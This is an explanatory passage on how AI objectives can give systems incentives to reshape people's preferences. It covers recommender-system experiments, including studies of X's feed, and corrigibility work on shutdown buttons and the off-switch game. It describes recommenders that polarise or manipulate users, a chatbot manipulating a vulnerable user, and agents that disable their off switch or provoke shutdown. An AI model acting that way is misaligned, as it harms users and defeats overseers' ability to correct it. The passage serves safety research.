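One exposure converts him, and one step without exposure turns him back. Suppose the designer lets Bob score each step by the preferences he has at that step, an aim called *real-time reward*. The first exposure costs 100 points and every later one earns 100, while leaving him alone earns 10 a step:

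| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob becomes advantageous at a horizon of three steps. A stronger objection would only delay this. Even if he scored the first exposure at −1,000, influence would become advantageous at 13 steps, because he objects only once and the gains continue.

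Bob could try to protect himself by objecting more strongly the longer the time horizon. But then the later Bob should be free to raise his own scores in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end.

They also prove a more general result for simple worlds with two sets of preferences, no chance events and no way back once the person has changed. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. The system loses reward only once, while bringing about the change, so over enough steps the loss hardly affects the average.

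One possible defense of real-time reward, that the system should convert Bob because the later Bob really is that happy, assumes that 100 points from one Bob mean as much as 100 from the other. Carroll and colleagues give an example where that assumption leads to an odd result. In one state of mind, a person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In the other, which the influence brings about, the person gives 20 more points to each. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15. Influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, although in both states the person would rather be left alone. The total is higher only because the influenced person scores both options higher. If the person valued being in that state, their scores for being influenced should already reflect that.

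### Eight possible aims

Most of the eight objectives add up scores in the same way,

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

and differ in which $\theta$ does the scoring. Choosing $\theta$ is choosing a vantage point on the path. Only a few objectives also limit what the system may do along the way.

| Objective | What it rewards | Does it constrain the path? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
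| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person rates it at the time ($\theta_t$) | No, vantage point only | Pays the system to change people who would score higher afterwards |
| Final reward | All steps, as the person rates them at the end ($\theta_H$) | No, vantage point only | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | All steps, as the person would have rated them at the start ($\theta_0$) | No, vantage point only | Can lock people in, or satisfy an old wish at the cost of present misery |
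| Natural-shifts reward | Each step, by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system | No, vantage point only | Gives up on improving on natural change, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Privileged reward | All steps, by one set of preferences that the designer selects ($\theta^*$) | No, vantage point only | Somebody has to select the right set |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, as the person rates it now | No, but it limits how far ahead the system plans | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
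| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward | Yes: preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Forbids welcome changes too, and often permits only inaction |
| ParetoUD | Improvements on inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Partly: each set has a veto, but nothing limits how preferences change | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward fails fastest in Bob's case. A single exposure converts him, and he then scores that exposure at 100, so final reward favors influencing him even when the AI plans only one step ahead.

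Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, because the system gains nothing by making him like them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the system's best plan is to keep him one, and to push him back if he somehow loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Recording his preferences again every month might not help, because the system would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would ask to stay one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its aims from a client with unhealthy thought patterns might keep encouraging those patterns long after the client would otherwise have begun to question them.

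Lock-in can also mean blocking experiences that would change someone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who enjoys only delivering finished soups but would come to like handling onions by doing it. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to stop the player from putting an onion in a pot. Under real-time reward, it has a reason to block the plates until the player starts handling onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions scores more often.

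### The writer's curse

Optimizing for initial reward can even make people lose the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In the *writer's curse*, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10.

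If Derek's initial preferences are the standard, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same plan, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Under final reward, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then leave him alone, apparently so that he is ambitious when he gives the final score.

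The eight objectives recommend the following for Bob, Derek and a reader whose news feed could show clickbait. The reader enjoys clickbait at first, then loses trust in the feed.

| Objective | Bob, over three or more steps | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Keep him writing until the last step | News |
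| Initial | Leave him alone | Keep him writing | Clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Keep him writing | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the set selected | Depends on the set selected | Depends on the set selected |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Keep him writing | Clickbait until trust has gone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

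The last two objectives avoid bad advice in all three cases, but only by recommending inaction, which here means showing the ordinary news that the feed would show by default.

Developers don't usually pick from this list, but Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods resemble some of its entries. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period resemble real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. The same method resembles myopic reward if each whole answer counts as one step. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, for example that the system can infer a person's state of mind from what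 it observes.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about approval. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes further training a safety-trained model to get a thumbs-up from users. The model's reward rose, but in very rare cases it behaved manipulatively towards a vulnerable user, such as one with a methamphetamine addiction. Average approval would give little warning of such cases.

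### Why a shorter horizon is no general cure

Influencing Bob increases the system's total reward only over three or more steps, so a designer could prevent it by training the system to look only two steps ahead. Shortening the horizon can help in two ways. A system can't learn a form of persuasion that takes longer than its horizon, and it has less time to make up for the reward it loses while changing someone.

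But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. A news feed optimized only one step ahead shows clickbait because the loss of trust that follows isn't counted. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon doesn't rule out flattery either, since flattery can win approval in one step.

The best horizon may not be simply short or long. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that as the appeal of the new preferences wears off. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction earns 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6. It stays ahead up to 15 steps, but at 16 it falls behind again, with 15 points to inaction's 16. A designer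 who lengthened the horizon from five steps to ten to make the system more capable would create an incentive to influence people, and lengthening it to 20 would remove that incentive.

Real systems can influence people in many ways at once, and each may be rewarded over a different time horizon. Lengthening the horizon enough to remove the reward for clickbait might create one for getting users addicted.

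It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site recommends one video at a time, choosing each by predicting how long the viewer will stay that session. Its predictions depend on what it will recommend next, and each time it is retrained, it learns which videos lead to longer sessions under its latest policy. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session, provided the predictions are accurate enough. Real sites are messier because their users and videos keep changing, but a designer can't assume that a system is short-sighted just because it picks one item at a time.

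### The price of caution

Constrained real-time reward is the strictest option because it rules out influence altogether. Inaction is the best policy under it in all five of the worked examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies. The constraint also protects natural preference change, whether or not the change is worth protecting. If Bob were drifting towards conspiracy theories on his own, the system would not be allowed to slow him down, even by answering his questions accurately.

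ParetoUD is more flexible. A policy is *unambiguously desirable*, the "UD" in the name, if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that $\theta$ expects from the policy. Among the policies that pass, the system then has to pick one that no other passing policy beats for some $\theta$ without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues see the rule as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test for nudges, which has to favour a nudge both before and after it happens.

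The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying stuck is the worst outcome by Taylor's present preferences and by those Taylor would have as a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which one, but either is better than no help by all three sets of preferences.

ParetoUD works badly when the selves a system could produce include some that nobody would want to consult. The converted Bob has a veto because the system could convert him, even if it never converts anyone. As a result, the more ways a system has of changing people, the more possible selves can object, and the less it is allowed to do for the actual person. Leaving out selves that could arise only through manipulation would fix this, but someone would then have to decide what counts as manipulation, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid that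 judgment.

Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people would have good reason to reject or tends towards doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proof that each of these objectives can fail, but they don't claim that every possible objective must fail. They are fairly optimistic about what can be done in practice, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a friend's past and future selves.

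### Preferences that change without any AI

Three of the objectives (natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the system. A designer therefore needs to know how much people's preferences would change without it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much preferences change on their own over up to two weeks.

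Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

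The 404 people who completed at least three sessions with valid answers departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Someone who guessed every time would do so roughly 35% of the time, so the answers were far from random, though not fixed. People were less consistent when the choice was harder for them.

The researchers also built a simple statistical model of each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less closely the two models matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Programs trained to predict an individual's choices were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

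Some people came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been learning what mattered most to them, or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they found that people's choices alone weren't enough to tell the two apart. A designer would also have to ask people for their reasons.

These results create a problem for initial reward even without manipulation. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time, a system that asks once has a one in five chance of acting on a preference they would normally reject. The results also mean that a changed answer after a conversation with an assistant is weak evidence of influence, unless answers change more often than they do among people who had no conversation.

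Findings from laypeople answering hypothetical questions over a few days may not apply to transplant doctors, or to anyone's deeper values over ten years. Asking people what they want, even carefully, may also slightly change what they want. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people's preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

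### Preferences about the change itself

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model's reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. The functions score what the system does, so a person's meta-preferences appear only indirectly, in how they rate the system's actions.

This matters for Bob and for Diana, the tired woman with an AI trainer, because a formula that uses only their scores can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the designer also asks them both how they would feel about the change. Diana hates being nudged when she is tired, but even then she would be glad to become more energetic. Bob is horrified at the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist. A formula that includes these answers can treat the two cases differently.

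The outcome depends on how the designer uses the new information. If the designer adds Bob's horror to real-time reward as a 1,000-point penalty on the change, the system will still convert him at a horizon of 14 steps. If the designer instead forbids any change that the person rejects beforehand, the system won't convert Bob at any horizon, and the trainer may still nudge Diana. For Bob and Diana, at least, this rule prevents unwanted influence without forcing the system into inaction.

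Derek's case also becomes easier. He may well endorse a push towards poetry, and the rule would allow it. If the assistant also needs his agreement to keep pushing, it has to stop when he comes to hate life as a poet. Initial reward handled his case badly because his first agreement decided everything that followed.

The rule fails if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist. In the model, he would change back without the feed's influence, so showing him more videos prevents a change instead of causing one, and a ban on unwelcome changes wouldn't apply. The designer could extend the ban to cover interference with natural change, but Bob, as a conspiracy theorist, would gladly agree to the interference. Protecting him would require giving more weight to what he wanted earlier, or to what he would want after some time away from the feed.

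Like Finley's feed, Bob's could change his meta-preferences (his preferences about his preferences) before he is asked for his agreement. Carroll and colleagues mention a reply from the economist George, that most changes affect ordinary preferences but not meta-preferences, so meta-preferences can still serve as a standard for judging ordinary ones. This is plausible for someone who takes up smoking but still wishes they didn't smoke, and much less plausible for a convert, because the conversion also changed their idea of a good change.

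Kanwal and Tran propose the same standards for everyone, which avoids having to ask each person. Changes in someone's values should be coherent and well informed, stay within limits, be ones the person would endorse on reflection, and leave the person more able to act for themselves. These standards would rule out Bob's conversion whatever he said about it afterwards. They would also go against the wishes of some people who know what they are asking for, such as someone who wants a religious retreat to change them completely, because the limits on influence would count against so large a change.

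## Recommender systems that shape preferences

The feed that converts Bob is hypothetical, but researchers have looked for the same effect in recommender systems, first in simulations and then among users of X (formerly Twitter).

### How a feed can gain by changing its users

A recommender usually earns reward when people click, and some tastes produce more clicks than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* gives two reasons: a site may have more content for one taste than for another, and people with a strong taste may click more than people with a mild one. A system that plans far enough ahead can therefore earn more reward by first moving people towards tastes that produce more clicks.

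Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, but seeing ten right-wing posts would annoy them enough to raise their click rate on left-wing posts to 75%. Over 30 posts, a feed that shows only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. A feed that starts with ten right-wing posts would average 16, with 1 from those ten and 15 from the 20 left-wing posts that follow. Provoking the user therefore produces more clicks on average if the feed is optimized over at least 19 posts.

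The percentages come from a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, where 75% was the highest possible click rate. The number of posts it takes to provoke the user is invented. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the strategy *user tampering*. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

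Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender offered 30 articles, one at a time, to one of five simulated users. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side strengthened left-wing and right-wing users' preference for their own side, an assumption loosely based on research into polarisation on social media. The researchers trained the recommender with ordinary Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, unlike the neural-network version that large sites would use.

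With left-wing users, the strategy had three phases. In the first quarter of the session, the recommender mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to these users, who by then had become more left-wing. Right-wing users got the reverse, and centrists, whom the recommender could not polarise, mostly got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with simulated users not used in training.

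A much cruder recommender got a similar reward. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the trained system kept learning to polarise people even though doing so added little reward. It is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a designer could give up tampering with little loss of reward. The researchers built the opportunity for tampering into their simulated users. They showed that a standard method will find such an opportunity, but not how often real sites offer one.

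### Checking a recommender before release

Two years before the comparison of eight objectives, Micah Carroll and three other researchers proposed a way to forecast how a new recommender would change people. The method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* has four steps:

1. *Learn how users change.* The designers train a neural network on records of what earlier feeds offered and what people picked. The network estimates a person's preferences at each moment, and a formula that the designers supply turns those preferences into a predicted choice.
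2. *Simulate the new recommender.* The new system picks a list of items, the network predicts the person's choice, and that choice is added to the person's history. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of where the person's preferences would go.
3. *Estimate natural preference change.* Ideally, this would be how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the content and choose freely. Nobody has such data, so the designers simulate a recommender that picks items at random.
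4. *Penalise departures from trusted shifts.* The designers list some ways of changing, which the paper calls *safe shifts*, and train the new system to stay close to them.

The paper uses two trusted shifts: no change at all, and the change under a random recommender. At each step, the new system then earns

$$\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

All three terms score the item the person has just picked. The first uses the person's current preferences ($u_t^{\pi}$), the second their starting preferences ($u_0$), and the third the preferences they would have had under a random recommender ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$). The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. If a feed has led Bob to love conspiracy theories, another conspiracy video he picks scores well on the first term and badly on the second. It also scores badly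 on the third if random videos would not have led him to love them.

The team tested the method on simulated users who became more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions, which gave a recommender a reason to move them. A recommender trained for long-run engagement gathered nearly everyone's tastes in one spot. One that looked a single step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives each system's total score by the three sets of preferences, with equal weights:

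| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run system without a penalty is the best of the four in the first column, which is roughly what a company would see in its click data, but the worst in the next two. The penalty lowered the long-run system's engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

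The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The method also worked in a better test, where the designers had only the learned model of users to train on. With the true simulated users, the penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The unpenalised system's score under the learned model was 7.17, so a designer relying on that model would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how bad the worse one was.

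The method's weak point is that its designers choose which shifts to trust. Trusting only the starting preferences would bring back reward lock-in. Adding a random recommender helps, but its picks still depend on what people have put in the pool. If supporters of one party write 70% of the posts on a site, they will also write about 70% of a random feed, and the method will count the drift this causes as natural. Even in the simulation, the random recommender moved people's tastes, roughly in the opposite direction from the other systems.

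No list of trusted shifts can be complete either, so the penalty will discourage some welcome changes. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution, and they also suggest treating a large departure from the list as a reason to investigate. That seems the better use of the method, since other people can then argue about whether the change was bad. When the penalty is part of training, the company has already decided that question before anyone outside hears of it.

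### Training as if influence earned nothing

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They call part of an agent's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. They then draw a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For a feed, two of the routes from a recommendation to its reward are

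$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{click}$$

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{preferences} \to \text{later clicks}$$

The first route is how a feed is supposed to earn its reward. The second gives it a possible incentive to change people, and without a route of that kind no such incentive can exist. A *path-specific objective* trains the agent as if the second route carried no effect. Let $Z_a$ be the preferences that follow from action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ those that would have followed from some default action. The agent then maximises

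$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad U(a, Z_a)$$

In the example of the provoked user, the ten right-wing posts still get 1 click. But the 20 left-wing posts after them now count at the old rate of 40%, so they add 8. The total is 9, compared with 12 for showing only left-wing posts. Provoking the user never gives a higher total, however far ahead the system plans.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. The researchers think this flexibility is often desirable,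 but the agent also has no reason to pull anyone out of the river.

Their second experiment shows why a recommender can still change people's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. They used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the change in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences kept drifting, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they kept showing people the topics they already liked. A feed can therefore narrow people's tastes just by predicting them well, and it could lead Finley to love jazz even with no incentive to change his tastes.

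The training can be described as removing intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definitions, an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if a route leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Cutting that route is worthwhile because a system that is trying to change people will look for their weak spots. But people whose tastes have narrowed may not care much whether the feed intended that change.

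The approach is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut even if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many sides. They also describe how this could fail, for example if the posts that most interest someone are also the ones that would radicalise them. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single bad case can show.

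Designers who use the method still have to choose a default. The researchers tried frozen preferences, a simple forecast and a random recommender, and all three reduced drift by similar amounts. One drawback of freezing preferences, as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, is that someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would still be shown very little of it. Designers must also decide what to treat as delicate. The simulation protected people's preferences but left the system free to build up their loyalty to the site. Anyone worried about compulsive use might want to prevent that too.

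### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Simulated users change in whatever way the programmer decides. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied real users without X's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered and hid some of those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow.

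The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the study amounted to two experiments. It measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the other 3,759.

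| Effect on political attitudes (plus means more conservative) | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Index of all these political attitudes, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.02 |

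All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The individual estimates are imprecise, and the 7.4-point effect, for instance, could plausibly be anything from 1.8 to 13 points. The estimate for the index is more precise because it combines all the questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identities may change more slowly than opinions on current issues. The shift in opinions seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

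Gauthier and colleagues also collected posts from both feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts 3% more likely, and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People whose algorithm was switched on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so going back to the chronological setting would not have restored their old feed.

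This explanation fits the asymmetry well, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, because the people who switched it off were a different group who had already been using it before the study began. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted differently because they were unusual, perhaps in caring more about control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they could not adjust for personality. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had not expected the effects to be so one-directional (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026), which is another reason to repeat the study.

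### Why a before-and-after comparison misses this

Suppose X had turned off the algorithm for a long-standing user, Priya, and compared her political opinions before and after. It would probably have found no change, and could have concluded that the algorithm doesn't affect politics. But it would have found the same result if the algorithm had changed her views two years earlier and the change had lasted. The two possibilities differ only in what happened before the first measurement.

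A large study during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow may explain this result too. In support, they cite a 2018 experiment in which political polarisation fell after people deactivated Facebook altogether, which also removed the accounts they followed.

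The study measured the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Those who stayed serve as the inaction baseline from research on side effects, with randomly chosen people in place of a simulation. The study could not compare people's attitudes before and after the switch, because the researchers asked about them only at the end. That comparison would have been unreliable anyway, because seven weeks of news about Trump and Ukraine reached everyone.

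The comparison has to account for the starting feed. If the researchers had compared everyone assigned to the algorithm with everyone assigned to the chronological feed, the large group who began on the algorithm would have outweighed the others. By the study's figures, the difference in the index would have been roughly 0.02 standard deviations instead of 0.12.

The result also shows that an off switch doesn't guarantee that an algorithm's effects can be undone. Every user could return to the chronological feed at any time, but doing so apparently didn't reverse the effects. To make them easier to reverse, a platform could record which accounts someone began to follow because of the algorithm and offer to remove them. Many people might decline, since they chose to follow those accounts and may be glad they did. But they probably didn't know at the time that the algorithm was favouring activists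 over news organisations.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one element of the algorithmic feed. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed on X and had a language model score the political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. They classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

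The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Three days of normal use were followed by seven of reordered feeds. In one experiment the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added hostile posts that agreed with the person's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged. People rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in a survey the day after the study ended and in short questions placed in the feed.

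| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The final effects on warmth are small, and their confidence intervals barely exclude zero. Still, two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the shifts last.

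The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in answers to questions inside the feed. In the survey afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt these emotions on social media over the past week, and their answers showed no significant effect. If the researchers had surveyed people only before and after, they would have missed a week of extra anger. Most participants would not have reported it as a problem with the feed either, since 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

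X's whole algorithm had no measurable effect on hostility between parties in one study, but a small reordering of the algorithmic feed reduced it in the other. This may be because switching to the chronological feed changes many things at once and still shows any hostile posts from accounts that people follow, while the extension moved hostile posts down whoever had written them. The studies also took place a year apart, so X's algorithm may have changed between them.

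The reordering had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, although a larger study might find a small one. This is more promising than the 30% loss of engagement in the 2022 simulation. The problem of who chooses the eight features remains. One of them is opposition to cooperation between the parties, an ordinary political opinion that some people hold for good reasons. Requiring four features makes the filter less likely to demote a post for that opinion alone.

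### A limit that users set for themselves

Users could also do some of the checking. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a person who, after each recommendation, compares their current opinion with their initial one. Whenever the gap exceeds a set tolerance, they click less often from then on. For example, they might halve their click rate each time, from 80% to 40% and then 20%.

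The researchers prove that a person's click rate falls towards zero if the recommendations and their friends' views stay far enough from the person's original opinion. The person's opinion then moves less than it would if they kept clicking at the same rate. The recommendations still influence the person somewhat through friends who keep clicking.

The rule depends on people noticing how far their opinions have moved, and they often don't. The model also assumes that opinions tend to drift back once someone stops clicking, and the results from X give some reason to doubt that. Like the numerical limits on opinion change, the rule takes no account of why someone's opinion moved.

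## Keeping an AI system open to correction

People can weaken a feed's influence on them by clicking less, but this doesn't stop or redirect the feed itself. A corrigible system is one that people can stop or redirect at every step, so corrigibility is a property of the path. Suppose an AI agent reorganises a company's files overnight. At one o'clock it disables its off switch so that nobody can interrupt the work, and at five it turns the switch back on. In the morning the files are in order and the switch works. A before-and-after comparison would show nothing wrong, even though for four hours nobody could have stopped the agent.

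### Why an agent might resist

An agent can have a reason to resist correction without valuing its own survival. Whatever its goal is, it will usually achieve less of it after somebody shuts it down or gives it a different one. Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They listed five things that its *utility function*, the score it maximises, should do:

1. Make the agent shut down if someone presses the button.
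2. Give it no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. Give it no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. Let it build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, make it pursue its normal task.

It is hard to set the right reward for an agent that shuts down on command. If finishing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by blocking the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 30, it gains by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Penalties for deception don't solve this, because the agent still has a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

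*Utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, makes the two outcomes equally valuable. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives compensation of

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

Here $a$ is what the agent did beforehand, $U_N$ is its score for the normal task and $U_S$ is its score for shutting down. In the example, the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8. Shutting down is then worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as finishing, so the agent won't give up any score to block the button or to provoke someone into pressing it.

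Unfortunately, the compensation also covers damage the agent does to its own shutdown system. Suppose it is writing software for the cranes on a building site, and it can save a minute by leaving out the code that stops them. If the cranes keep moving after somebody presses the button, the shutdown score falls, but the compensation rises by the same amount. The agent will therefore leave out the code for any saving, which violates the fourth condition.

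The formula can even reward an agent for pressing its own button when its luck is bad. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press becomes 10, and the agent also gets 10 in compensation after tails. An agent that couldn't reach its button might get the same result by doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down.

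Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but they found the crane problem harder. It isn't clear how much effort an agent should spend on keeping its switch working, since an agent that put this above everything else could end up checking the switch forever. Even the command to stop needs interpretation, because a crane that halts immediately may leave a heavy load hanging over people.

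### A reason to let people decide

An agent that is indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give an agent such a reason. Their agent tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

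Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

If the person knows whether the action is good and stops it only when it is bad, letting them decide is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

Switching itself off is worth 0, so the agent should let the person decide. This is another example of option value, because the person's decision gives the agent information it lacks.

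The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. When the probability $p$ that the action is good is at least two thirds, waiting is better by $20(1-p)$. The last column below shows what happens if the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, in either direction.

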